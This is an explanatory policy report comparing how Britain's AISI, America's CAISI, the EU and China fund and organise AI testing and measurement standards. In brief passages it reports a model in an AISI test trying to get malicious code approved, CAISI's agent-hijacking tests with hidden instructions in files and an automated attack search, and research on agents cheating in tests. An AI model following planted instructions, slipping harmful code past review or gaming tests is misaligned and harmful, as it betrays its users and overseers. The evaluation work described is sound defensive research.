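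Britain's institute, AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government designed it to work like a start-up inside the civil service so it could recruit quickly from AI companies and universities. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and focused its remit on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons.

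Neither Congress nor Parliament had passed a law creating these institutes, so the two governments could redirect them without legislators' approval. Both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names within five months of each other. NIST as a whole is better protected because Congress set out its functions in a 1901 act.

AISI also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which gives grants for work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Research grants suit this field because nobody yet knows how to measure what matters most, including whether a system has hidden aims, and researchers must invent good tests before a testing institute can use them.

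Britain divides AI measurement between two bodies. AISI tests the most capable general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) studies how far people can trust AI that processes measurements, such as readings from sensors and medical instruments, which is closer to its traditional work on uncertainty. In the United States, NIST does both kinds of work. Its CAISI tests frontier models, while its older Information Technology Laboratory evaluates AI that generates text, images, video and code, and studies the effects of AI systems in use. IFP thinks the two American units overlap so much that NIST could partly fund a larger CAISI by changing its internal priorities.

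### Whether Britain really spends eight times as much

The American centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News. That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, claimed in February 2026 that AISI had ten times CAISI's funding and staff. Senator Young's office published the statement in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements for a bill to strengthen CAISI.

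Both ratios compare the whole of AISI with a small part of NIST's AI work. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement science. Up to $10 million of this was for CAISI, according to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. AISI's budget is only about one and a half times that $55 million. This comparison is also inexact, because it leaves out the AI work of Britain's NPL. Still, it suggests the American shortage is mainly in testing frontier models, and much less in AI measurement generally.

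IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain does. This looks too high. The federal budget is about $7.1 trillion, so $850 million is 0.012 per cent of it. AISI's $80 million would be the same share only if the British government spent about $670 billion a year, and it spends more than twice that.

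The theory that AI measurement gives an industrial advantage to the country that funds it does not explain Britain's generous funding well. Most of the reported value of TREC, the American search engine tests, stayed in the United States because the big search companies were there. The developers that AISI helps are mostly American-owned, so when AISI finds a weakness in a model, an American company usually gets to fix it.

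Britain mainly gains information. AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model tried to get malicious code approved, gave British officials information they needed about a product they did not control. That may well justify the cost on security grounds. The United States can benefit too, because CAISI has a cooperation agreement with AISI.

### How CAISI gets access and what it has produced

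CAISI has signed memoranda of understanding with frontier AI laboratories that let its staff test models before and after release, according to slides NIST prepared for its advisory committee in March 2026. The laboratories waive their terms of service, which would otherwise forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards. CAISI shares its results with the laboratories in confidence so they can improve those safeguards. It has separate research agreements with organisations such as METR, Scale and Carnegie Mellon University, which give it access to private benchmarks and data.

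CAISI also chairs a task force on national security testing. Its members include the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the defence, energy and homeland security departments. Few small institutes could assemble that range of expertise, and a chemical weapons test needs specialists whom CAISI could not keep busy all year.

Some of CAISI's most developed technical work concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file and an AI agent working for someone else reads and follows them. To test for this, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It described the first experiments in January 2025 and released its improved evaluation code.

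A fixed list of attacks tends to make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker who fails will try something different. CAISI therefore built an automated evolutionary search for attacks, which tries many hidden instructions, keeps the most promising, alters them and tries again. CAISI measures how much searching it takes to break each model. This measure is better defined than "security", although the models might rank differently under a more effective search program.

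CAISI reported that Chinese models were much more vulnerable to hijacking than American ones. Foreign buyers have some reason to be wary of this finding, because *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" among the aims of a bigger CAISI. NIST's face recognition tests were credible partly because NIST published rankings with Chinese companies at the top. CAISI's finding may be just as accurate, but the centre has a declared interest in the result, so outsiders need to be able to repeat the test, and releasing the code helps them do so.

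By March 2026 CAISI had also published evaluations of DeepSeek's models, research on how agents cheat in tests, and guidance on benchmarks, statistics and monitoring after release. NIST ended its slides by asking the advisory committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

ABC News gives the centre's budget as $10 million and IFP gives it as $15 million. Both figures are defensible, because IFP includes a loan:

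| Fiscal year | Appropriation for the centre | Additional money |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | None received; loan announced in July 2024 |
| 2025 | 2024 level carried over | About half of a $10 million loan |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About half of the same loan |
| 2027 | $27–28 million requested, not yet enacted | None announced |

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies improve their information technology. IFP spreads it evenly over two years, so it counts the centre's fiscal 2026 funding as $10 million plus $5 million from the loan. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers write that agencies usually must repay such money in full within five years. By then NIST had received almost 60 per cent of the loan and repaid 20 per cent, but Egan and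 colleagues could not tell which account the repayments came from.

If the centre had to repay $2 million a year out of its own appropriation, it would have $13 million to spend in 2026 and $8 million in a year without new borrowing. Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but appropriated "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so NIST could have given the centre less without breaking its instructions.

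### How IFP reaches $84 million

IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do all the tasks it has under the White House's AI Action Plan. IFP divided those tasks into four groups and estimated the staff needed for each, after talking to members of evaluation organisations and comparing its numbers with AISI's. A specialist costs about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs.

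The four groups come to $52 million. IFP then adds leadership and support staff, 10 per cent for overheads, and allowances for outside contracts and computing. The figure for leadership and support below is the amount needed to reach IFP's total, assuming that the first four rows cover only staff:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
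| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working on international standards | $10.2 million |
| Leadership and support staff (inferred) | $12.7 million |
| Overheads, at 10% of staff costs | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants, at 10% of staff costs and overheads | $7.1 million |
| Computing, at 8% of staff costs and overheads | $5.7 million |
| **Total** | **$84.0 million** |

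IFP assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which would cost between $5 million and $9 million. The amount in the inferred row is larger than that, so the rest presumably pays for leadership.

Egan and colleagues estimated that a similar centre would cost $59.2 million. They assumed almost the same cost per employee and slightly less computing, but only 100 employees, whereas IFP's total implies about 185. They also set aside $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel. The gap between the two estimates therefore comes mostly from different views of how much testing the government should do itself.

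IFP is probably too optimistic in assuming that evaluations will run for many years before they need major updates, leaving engineers free to move on to other work. METR's set of tasks became unreliable for the best models within months. A centre that has to keep replacing its tests would need those engineers permanently.

IFP calls $84 million an exceptional return on investment but does not estimate what the evaluations would be worth. Its comparison with the price of one F-35 fighter shows only that the United States can afford the centre. Swann's S-shaped curve gives a better reason to consider a larger budget, because a measurement programme may achieve very little until it is big enough to produce results that people can use. It is hard to say whether CAISI, at $10 million, is below that point, but IFP's own minimum for a useful centre is $26 million.

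### What Congress has done for fiscal 2027

President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 came close to that minimum. Gates and Szakal, who work for NIST, say it would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million. IFP puts the new total at $27 million. The extra money would pay for faster testing of frontier systems, studies of Chinese models and assessments of progress in AI.

The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Excluding CAISI, whose funding would rise, the laboratories would lose about $132 million, or 16 per cent. This cut is hard to reconcile with the aim of strengthening AI testing, which needs the statisticians and computer scientists whom the laboratory budget supports.

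In April 2026 ARI (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities, companies and IFP, asked the House Appropriations Committee to increase funding for both NIST and CAISI. In May the committee approved its spending bill for the Commerce Department and related agencies by 32 votes to 28, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. In November the Senate committee's total for the same group of agencies was $81.1 billion, according to its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, compared with $77.3 billion in the House.

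Neither bill had become law by early December. Congress had passed a stopgap that kept spending at current levels until 11 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. Two months into the fiscal year, the centre was still working with the previous year's money. It is hard for managers to offer researchers permanent jobs when a funding increase has only been requested.

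### Four proposals for a redesign

American legislators and think tanks have proposed four main changes:

| Proposal | What it would do | Suggested funding |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Establish the existing centre in law | $20 million to $100 million a year |
| Federally funded research centre | Have an outside organisation run a national AI laboratory for the Commerce Department | A few tens of millions of dollars a year to well over $100 million |
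| NIST foundation | Let a non-profit body raise private money for NIST's projects | Gifts from companies and philanthropies |
| Independent clearinghouse | Accredit private auditors and assign them to AI developers | Fees from developers that choose to join |

The proposals for a statute have gone furthest. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell's Future of AI Innovation Act would authorise the centre and create shared facilities for testing AI. The stated purpose of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is to keep the United States ahead in AI research, development and evaluation. The committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026 and added research on interpretability and standards for AI agents to the centre's tasks.

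The House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. A broader House draft, which would also override state AI laws, includes $300 million over three years, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Opposition to overriding state laws could therefore delay the testing money.

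Even the larger sum would only be authorised. In the American system, an authorising law sets out what an agency may do and how much Congress may give it, but the money comes from a separate appropriation each year. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not have prevented the delay of autumn 2026.

The other designs have their own financial weaknesses. A federally funded research centre also needs yearly appropriations, although its long contract with the government makes planning easier. Private donors can stop giving, and developers can leave a voluntary fee scheme. The National Bureau of Standards' fees never covered most of its costs, despite its supporters' promises.

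IFP also suggests that other agencies could temporarily buy evaluations from CAISI. The Kelly committee found in 1953 that a moderate amount of paid work for other agencies could support a laboratory's basic research, but that too much could crowd it out. A centre with $10 million of its own funding would reach that point quickly.

### Hiring people whom AI companies also want

A research centre outside the civil service should help most with pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that people fresh from a doctorate often earn twice the normal federal maximum at an AI company, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the maximum. The maximum is $195,200, so these salaries are about $390,000 and at least $976,000. IFP budgets the federal maximum for everyone. Paying just 20 senior researchers the industry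 rate would add nearly $16 million a year in salaries.

A federally funded research centre can set its own pay because a university or non-profit company runs it under contract, as the California Institute of Technology does with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. But the government still has to supply enough money. The Federation cites the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person for everything, including buildings and equipment, so the institute can't be paying frontier AI salaries. An AI laboratory of the same size would cost $245 million a year even at IFP's rate of $350,000 per person.

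The Federation believes that freedom to publish and a public mission would attract some researchers at lower salaries, and notes that many top industry researchers have been seeking university posts despite much lower pay. If it is right, a laboratory that stops its staff from publishing loses one of its few advantages over companies in hiring.

Congress could also relax the existing centre's hiring rules. The Senate bill would expand the authority to hire critical technical experts, while the House bill would limit how many the centre can hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too, saying the right number was not yet clear.

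A foundation could pay for fellowships to bring people into NIST for a year or two. The clearinghouse would leave most of the hiring to private auditors. The government would still need its own experts to judge whether those auditors were competent, just as federal rules require an agency to show it can evaluate a research centre before creating one. NIST learned this with Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspect random-number generator, when it had too few cryptographers to judge the NSA's advice. All three outside bodies would therefore work better alongside a well-staffed CAISI than in place of it.

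### Access to models

A new organisation still needs access to models it can test. The Federation notes that much published research uses models that companies have already trained and released, which is enough for developing methods. Deciding whether a model is safe to release requires testing it earlier. New research centres have also taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time.

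Voluntary access can be uneven even within one government. IFP reports that the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still lacked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release, although the model was a large advance in autonomous hacking. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to become less adequate as developers have more to lose from transparency. They want the White House science office and CAISI to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary sharing fails.

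A statute could impose such a duty, but it would change the relationship with the companies. A developer that lets CAISI's staff test a model in confidence may also explain how its safeguards work and where it suspects problems. If compelled, it might hand over the model and volunteer nothing else. This is a reason to keep compulsion in reserve, as Egan and colleagues suggest, and it applies equally to AISI.

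### Independence from companies and ministers

The proposed clearinghouse addresses the companies' influence most directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI developers either test their own models or choose the vendors who do. Suppose ten auditors compete for 20 audits a year. An auditor that reports serious faults may get no work the next year if developers choose, but it can still expect two audits if the clearinghouse assigns them by lot.

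But the scheme is voluntary, so a developer with a dangerous model could stay out. Membership would be worth more if large buyers required an audit from the clearinghouse.

If AI developers became a foundation's main donors, they would gain more influence over AI testing and have the same conflict of interest as a merchant who defines the pound he sells by. The foundation could limit the problem by accepting their gifts only for general training or fellowships, and leaving tests of their models to be publicly funded.

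None of the proposals fully protects evaluators from ministers. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is one reason it wants private auditors, but its clearinghouse would still be under direct government oversight. A contract puts some distance between a research centre and its sponsor, particularly if the sponsor sets the objectives and lets the centre choose its methods. The Department of Energy's research centres have complained of micromanagement, though, and a centre that wants its contract renewed has reason to avoid embarrassing its sponsor.

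The American centre reports informally to the White House. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, some critics worry that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry, while others argue that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. AISI faces the same trade-off permanently because it is part of a ministry. Ministers' interest probably helps explain its larger budget, but they can also change its priorities, as they did in February 2025.

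A statute could at least adopt the Kelly committee's division, with ministers setting general policy and the centre's director settling technical questions. Congress could also require the centre to publish its methods and results by a fixed date and to give written reasons for anything it withholds on security grounds. If the centre stopped publishing again, as it did in 2026, it would then have to explain why.

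## How the European Union and China tie AI measurement to law and planning

The American and British institutes can test an AI model before release only if its developer agrees. In the European Union, developers of certain AI systems must show that the systems meet legal requirements before selling them, which creates demand for tests. In China, the demand comes from state plans, which set targets for new instruments, methods and standards.

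### From the AI Act to the market

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley explains. Many of its requirements concern systems that it classes as high-risk. One example, from the trade association Leaseurope, is software that assesses people's creditworthiness. A company selling such software must manage its risks, keep logs and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not give an acceptable error rate or a way to measure one. The EU leaves such details to documentary standards, so the usual route to market has five steps:

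1. At the European Commission's request, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write a standard for a requirement of the Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does the drafting.
2. The Commission checks that the finished standard accurately reflects the law, and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
3. A company that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators assume it meets the matching requirement unless they find evidence that it does not.
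4. The company carries out a conformity assessment. The Act lets sellers of credit-scoring software do this themselves, but some biometric systems need an outside assessor.
5. The company signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and can sell the system throughout the EU.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the review in the second step as substantive, so approval by CEN and CENELEC alone does not give a standard legal weight. Companies may ignore a harmonised standard, but they must then prove by other means that they comply. JTC 21's members therefore have a lot of influence over what the law requires in practice. In January 2025, a complainant to the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the committee.

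### Late standards and new deadlines

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly to let companies see the standards before they had to comply. The EU published the final amendments on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products.

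An earlier version of the change would have started the countdown to the compliance deadline only once the standards were available, with 2 December 2027 as the latest possible deadline for standalone systems. That would have protected companies from having to comply without guidance, but also given any company that wanted a delay a reason to slow the drafting. A fixed date gives those companies a reason to finish the standards on time.

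In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) took what they called an exceptional and temporary step to speed up the work. National members and other interested parties still comment on each draft during the enquiry stage. If the outcome is positive, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote, publish the standard and deal with the comments in the next version. A flawed test method that a laboratory points out during the enquiry could therefore remain in the first edition, and companies would be using it before the next version appears.

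The first major result was EN 18286, a quality management standard. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gave a publication date of 4 August, two days after the high-risk rules were originally due to apply, and still classed it as "Not Harmonized".

Other standards are further behind. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft on the Act's risk requirements, went out for enquiry in May 2026. A draft on logging, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, reached the same stage that month, more than 15 months after its due date. The logging standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, which would leave about six months before the new deadline for the Commission to review it and then for companies to apply it. A second delay half as long as the first would use up those six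 months.

According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was developing 35 more. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work but doesn't explain how to measure what its AI does, so a developer could follow it carefully and still sell credit-scoring software that misjudges applicants. Committees probably find procedures easier to standardise than accuracy or robustness, because researchers still disagree about what many AI benchmarks measure. Under the Act, the Commission is to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods with the help of metrology bodies, so Europe's legislators knew that measurement science lagged behind the law.

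### Who does the testing in Europe

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate these models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Neither the American centre nor Britain's AISI has comparable powers, but the Commission also needs people who can design good tests.

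France has much of the relevant expertise. On 31 January 2025 it launched INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, to protect national security and build public trust. INESIA brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute INRIA, the digital regulation unit PEReN and the national metrology laboratory LNE. By then LNE had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics over more than 15 years (LNE, 2025). Most of that work came before the AI Act, so demand for AI measurement existed in Europe before the law required any.

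French organisations were also part of the winning bids for all five of the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities for AI. By the end of 2024 France was coordinating a project to prepare the facilities that would test compliance with the Act. If the Commission relies on such laboratories, they will need to stay independent of the developers that pay them for other tests.

### Metrology in China's plans

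In January 2022 China's State Council published a metrology plan for 2021 to 2035. The council's official summary, *China to further develop metrology* (2022), describes measurement as fundamental to innovation, industry and national defence. The plan called for a modern national measurement system by 2025 and overall strength among the world's best by 2035. Provinces then adapted it to their own industries. The Inner Mongolia government's *内蒙古自治区贯彻落实《计量发展规划（2021—2035年）》实施方案* (2022) calls metrology an important sign of a nation's core competitiveness and aims to lead China in measurement for the dairy industry.

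Dependence on foreign suppliers was a large part of the motive. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reported in 2022 that 41 of the 44 Chinese cities with a metro used measuring devices from one Austrian company, NEXTSENSE, for maintenance. According to MERICS's *Light industry + metrology + high-tech SMEs*, China's leaders feared that foreign suppliers could cut off supplies. The Americans who campaigned for a national bureau in 1900 had a similar worry.

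Chinese officials apply the same reasoning to AI. In December 2025 Yang Lei of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) told a conference that Chinese AI had long relied on foreign chips, models and test methods. Yang described a move towards a "closed-loop" system in which China would supply all of these itself. The source for this account is the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) from SESEC, a project that the European Commission and Europe's standards bodies fund to follow Chinese standards.

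China's market regulator, SAMR, included AI among its 53 metrology tasks for 2026 (SESEC, *SAMR Sets 53 Metrology Work Priorities in 2026*). In May, SAMR and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, issued a guideline on AI metrology covering 14 sectors, including health care, manufacturing and transport. Li (2026), in *China standardizes AI testing to push industry from scale to quality*, interprets the guideline as a sign that the government wants AI that people can reliably verify, after years of rapid expansion.

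Part of the guideline resembles the American case for interpretability, calling for research on monitoring and describing the internal states of AI systems. The aim is to make AI performance "measurable, comparable and traceable", in Tang's translation (*Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities*, 2026). If both countries pursue and publish the same research, neither is likely to gain a lasting lead from it.

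The guideline also calls for three kinds of dataset: those of the highest metrological quality, standard reference datasets, and test datasets. These seem meant to give AI evaluators the shared reference they lack. However, Dai (2026), in *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, says the shared data should be used both to train and to evaluate AI. Unless the regulator keeps some of the data hidden from developers, the test scores will be unreliable.

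### Targets and results

Chinese agencies have announced many numerical targets for measurement and standards. MERICS lists those for manufacturing, and BMTA's *China’s 2030 metrology action plan* (2025), from a British measurement association, gives those for 2030:

| Plan | Deadline | Target |
|---|---|---|
| AI standards guide | 2026 | At least 50 national and sector standards, and participation in at least 20 international ones |
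| Industry ministry's plan for manufacturing metrology | 2027 | Breakthroughs in 100 technologies, 300 new or revised standards, 50 high-quality instrument companies and ten service institutions |
| Market regulator's metrology action plan | 2030 | Breakthroughs in more than 50 core technologies and more than 20 "global metrology benchmarks" |

Officials can meet targets like these without making any measurement more accurate. They decide what counts as a breakthrough, and a short glossary adds one standard to the total, just as a difficult test method does. Taking part in 20 international standards is also much easier than leading them.

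The funding for these plans is less clear. SAMR says it will build several AI metrology centres and start pilot projects in areas such as health care, but neither Tang nor Dai mentions a budget or an opening date. In August 2026 SAMR and the industry ministry took a step towards carrying out the 2030 plan by inviting project proposals, according to Zhitong Finance's *The two departments jointly launched a call for 2026 measurement projects* (2026).

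The clearest results so far are published documents. SESEC reported that by July 2025 the national AI standards committee had 43 published standards and 87 in development. The target of 50 therefore looked within reach, even if some of the 43 were older than the guide. Three national standards on large AI models followed in December, including one on test metrics and methods. CESI calls the series China's first national framework for evaluating such models. In April 2026 SAMR approved 16 guidance documents, which it announced in *中华人民共和国国家标准公告* (2026). The first sets out a framework for grading the intelligence of devices such as phones, televisions and smart glasses, because manufacturers had been competing on claims that buyers could not compare.

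China's work on AI standards is less unified than its plans suggest. One draft standard, which proposed a single way to program AI chips from different makers, drew overwhelmingly negative comments at an April 2026 workshop because many major chip producers could not meet its requirements, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). The industry ministry has also set up its own AI standards committee, which SESEC expects may compete with the national one.

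### Influence in the international committee

The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission run jointly. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) has provided its secretariat since the committee began in 2017, according to ISO.

China has sought influence in SC 42 mainly by sending experts. More than 100 take part, and they lead two of the committee's five working groups, on data and on computational methods. By December 2025 they had led the development of six published standards and were leading work on five more. iTeh's catalogue *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* lists 45 published standards from the committee, so Chinese experts led about 13 per cent of them. One of the six deals directly with AI measurement and covers how to assess software that sorts items into classes.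 Chinese experts are also leading work on its replacement, which will extend to other tasks such as recommending products.

Countries vote in ISO through their national standards bodies, so the EU has no vote of its own. As a liaison member, the Commission can see SC 42's documents, and the European Parliament can take part in working groups. Europe gets more influence by adopting an international standard and linking it to EU law. In 2024, for example, it adopted SC 42's guidance on AI risk management, which JTC 21 is building on. China's own standard for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk draws on the same guidance, so a company that has prepared for one regime has done some of the work for the other.

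This overlap has limits even where China leads the international work. Experts from Alibaba Cloud have contributed to SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI and drafted a Chinese standard on the same subject. They planned to keep the international framework but change so much of the technical content that the Chinese standard would not count as an adoption. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the Chinese standard first to gain a first-mover advantage.

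### Whether writing the standards wins the market

Officials in several countries believe standards decide who succeeds in a market. An ANSI newsletter (2025) reports that the organization's head, Laurie Locascio, called standards a competitive tool. It also quotes Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, head of the World Trade Organization, as saying that standards are the rules of the market and that meeting them means entering it. *认知对齐·场景深耕·生态协同* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a report from China Telecom's research institute, describes AI evaluation as core infrastructure that affects global competition in technology.

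Okonjo-Iweala's point is about meeting a standard, but a company that helps write one can gain further advantages. It knows the requirements before its competitors do, and can steer those requirements towards what its own products already achieve. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are among the companies leading work on a Chinese standard that grades how well businesses use AI. Both sell AI services, so they would benefit if the standard rewarded customers for working the way their products do.

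Figures on participation do not show how often this happens. According to China Daily, ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, told a conference that about 99 per cent of ISO's technical committees include Chinese experts and that China leads around 10 per cent of them. SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China's International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan* gives two official totals for the international standards China led over the same five years, 1,079 and 532. Officials evidently don't agree on what leading a standard means, and neither total measures sales.

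In some industries, China gained a strong market position before it gained influence over standards. MERICS noted in 2022 that China already dominated the supply chain for solar panels. Three years later, China was still developing the first international standard for calculating the panels' carbon footprint. Indonesia's high-speed railway between Jakarta and Bandung, a flagship project of China's Belt and Road programme, uses Chinese technical standards because China won the project. Those standards may now make it easier for Chinese suppliers to win later orders.

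A more direct benefit comes from mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's standards. SESEC reports that 44 countries mutually recognize a Chinese standard on iron pipe fittings, and that exports to them have become much more efficient. A manufacturer that meets the Chinese standard no longer has to show separately in each country that its fittings qualify. This helps companies that already make a competitive product.

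A country's standard can also fail abroad without ruining its industry. Germany's electrical industry continued to grow after the 1881 congress in Paris did not adopt Werner Siemens's unit of resistance. A country's suppliers can gain from a standard that foreigners designed, as American suppliers did from the encryption standard AES. But both standards were open to everyone. Companies have more to gain from writing a standard if it relies on their patents and rivals must pay to use them.

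Standards affect competition most when regulators or customers can exclude companies that do not meet them. China's assessment of AI risk management is formally voluntary, but SESEC expects state-affiliated and large private customers to ask European suppliers for it. The EU's AI Act openly restricts market entry to companies that meet its standards. China and the EU get their influence from the size of their markets, so a small country with an equally good standard would have much less.

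Foreign companies also have some influence over standards in China. They sit on 791 technical committees, 58 per cent of the total, according to SESEC. Their role in AI looks smaller, as Siemens was the only foreign company that helped develop the first two parts of the standard on large models.

China's aim of testing AI with its own methods may also conflict with its efforts to sell AI abroad. At a symposium in Beijing in April 2026, companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Xiaomi met officials to discuss the trouble Chinese AI firms have adapting to international standards. Foreign buyers may not accept a score from a Chinese test if they can't repeat the test themselves, which is one reason Chinese face recognition companies valued NIST's rankings.

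Europe could provide the next test of the claim, since it is writing detailed AI standards while American companies own most of the leading models. An American or Chinese developer that meets a harmonised European standard gets the same presumption of conformity as a European one. European companies might still gain from knowing the rules earlier and having advisers and laboratories nearby. But compliance could cost small European developers more, relative to their sales, than it costs a large American company that can spread the expense over many countries.

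## International coordination, from the Metre Convention to the AI measurement network

Chinese AI companies that want to sell abroad must persuade foreign buyers to trust Chinese tests. Many makers of physical instruments had a similar problem in the 1980s. Governments had cooperated on units of measurement since 1875, but their national laboratories only agreed in 1999 on a worldwide system for recognising each other's calibration certificates. AI testing institutes formed an international network in November 2024. They have compared their methods in several joint tests but have not agreed to accept each other's results.

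### A treaty and a small bureau

BIPM and OIML's *Metrology* dates the beginning of formal international collaboration in measurement science to 20 May 1875, when governments signed the Metre Convention. The convention is a treaty, and its member states meet in a General Conference, which adopts resolutions and sets the budget. Between conferences, the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) supervises the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), a small organisation at Sèvres, near Paris.

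The General Conference set the members' combined contribution for 2026 at about €13.6 million. BIPM divides this among them using the scale the United Nations uses for its own expenses, adjusted for the difference in membership and with limits on the largest and smallest shares. The money pays for staff, equipment and buildings. By comparison, Britain spends about £100 million a year on its own measurement laboratories. BIPM can stay small because the national institutes remain independent and do most of the joint work.

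In March 2026 the committee had a South African president, an American vice-president and a Chinese member, according to BIPM (2026). The United States and China were competing over AI at the time but still helping to run the system of shared units.

### Why certificates stopped at the border

Countries that shared a kilogram did not necessarily trust each other's calibrations. *The CIPM MRA* (Henson, 2015) explains that many US regulators accepted an instrument only if NIST itself had calibrated it. This was slow and expensive for foreign manufacturers, and NIST had to handle their requests on top of its work for Americans.

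From the early 1980s, institutes in the major trading countries compared their standards with NIST's and signed bilateral agreements. NIST still had to convince American regulators, often case by case, and smaller countries did too little trade to make an agreement with them a priority. The number of agreements also grows quickly. If each of n institutes needs one with every other, the total is:

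n(n − 1) / 2

For 38 institutes that is 703 agreements, and for 94 it is 4,371.

The CIPM noticed the problem in 1983 but was reluctant to intervene between sovereign countries. Pressure to intervene grew in the early 1990s, when Europe was rapidly accrediting more commercial calibration laboratories. Accreditors needed to know which national institutes could do what they claimed. Regional groups of institutes had also begun to run their own comparisons and needed a way to link them.

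The institutes' directors went through a draft agreement line by line in February 1997 and discussed it in detail again in 1998. Many institutes were not used to having foreign colleagues review their work. On 14 October 1999, directors from 38 countries and representatives of two international organisations signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement.

### How mutual recognition works

An institute has to go through four steps before others recognise its certificates for a particular kind of measurement:

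1. **Comparison.** Several institutes measure the same object or material. The organisers publish every result, with its uncertainty, so anyone can see how far the institutes differ.
2. **Quality review.** The institute sets up a formal quality system, usually based on the same international standard that commercial laboratories follow. Its regional group of institutes reviews this system.
3. **Review of claims.** The institute states what it can measure and how accurately. Experts from its own region check the claim, and then experts from at least one other region do the same.
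4. **Publication.** BIPM adds the approved claim to a public database. The other institutes agree to recognise certificates that fall within it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two laboratories measure the same resistor. One gets 100.0002 ohms and the other 100.0009, and each states an uncertainty of 0.0003. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is:

√(0.0003² + 0.0003²) ≈ 0.0004 ohms

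The results differ by 0.0007 ohms, so at least one laboratory has probably made a mistake or claimed too much accuracy. Without the comparison, the two certificates would have looked equally good. BIPM can also hide a database entry when a problem is found, and restore it once the institute has fixed it.

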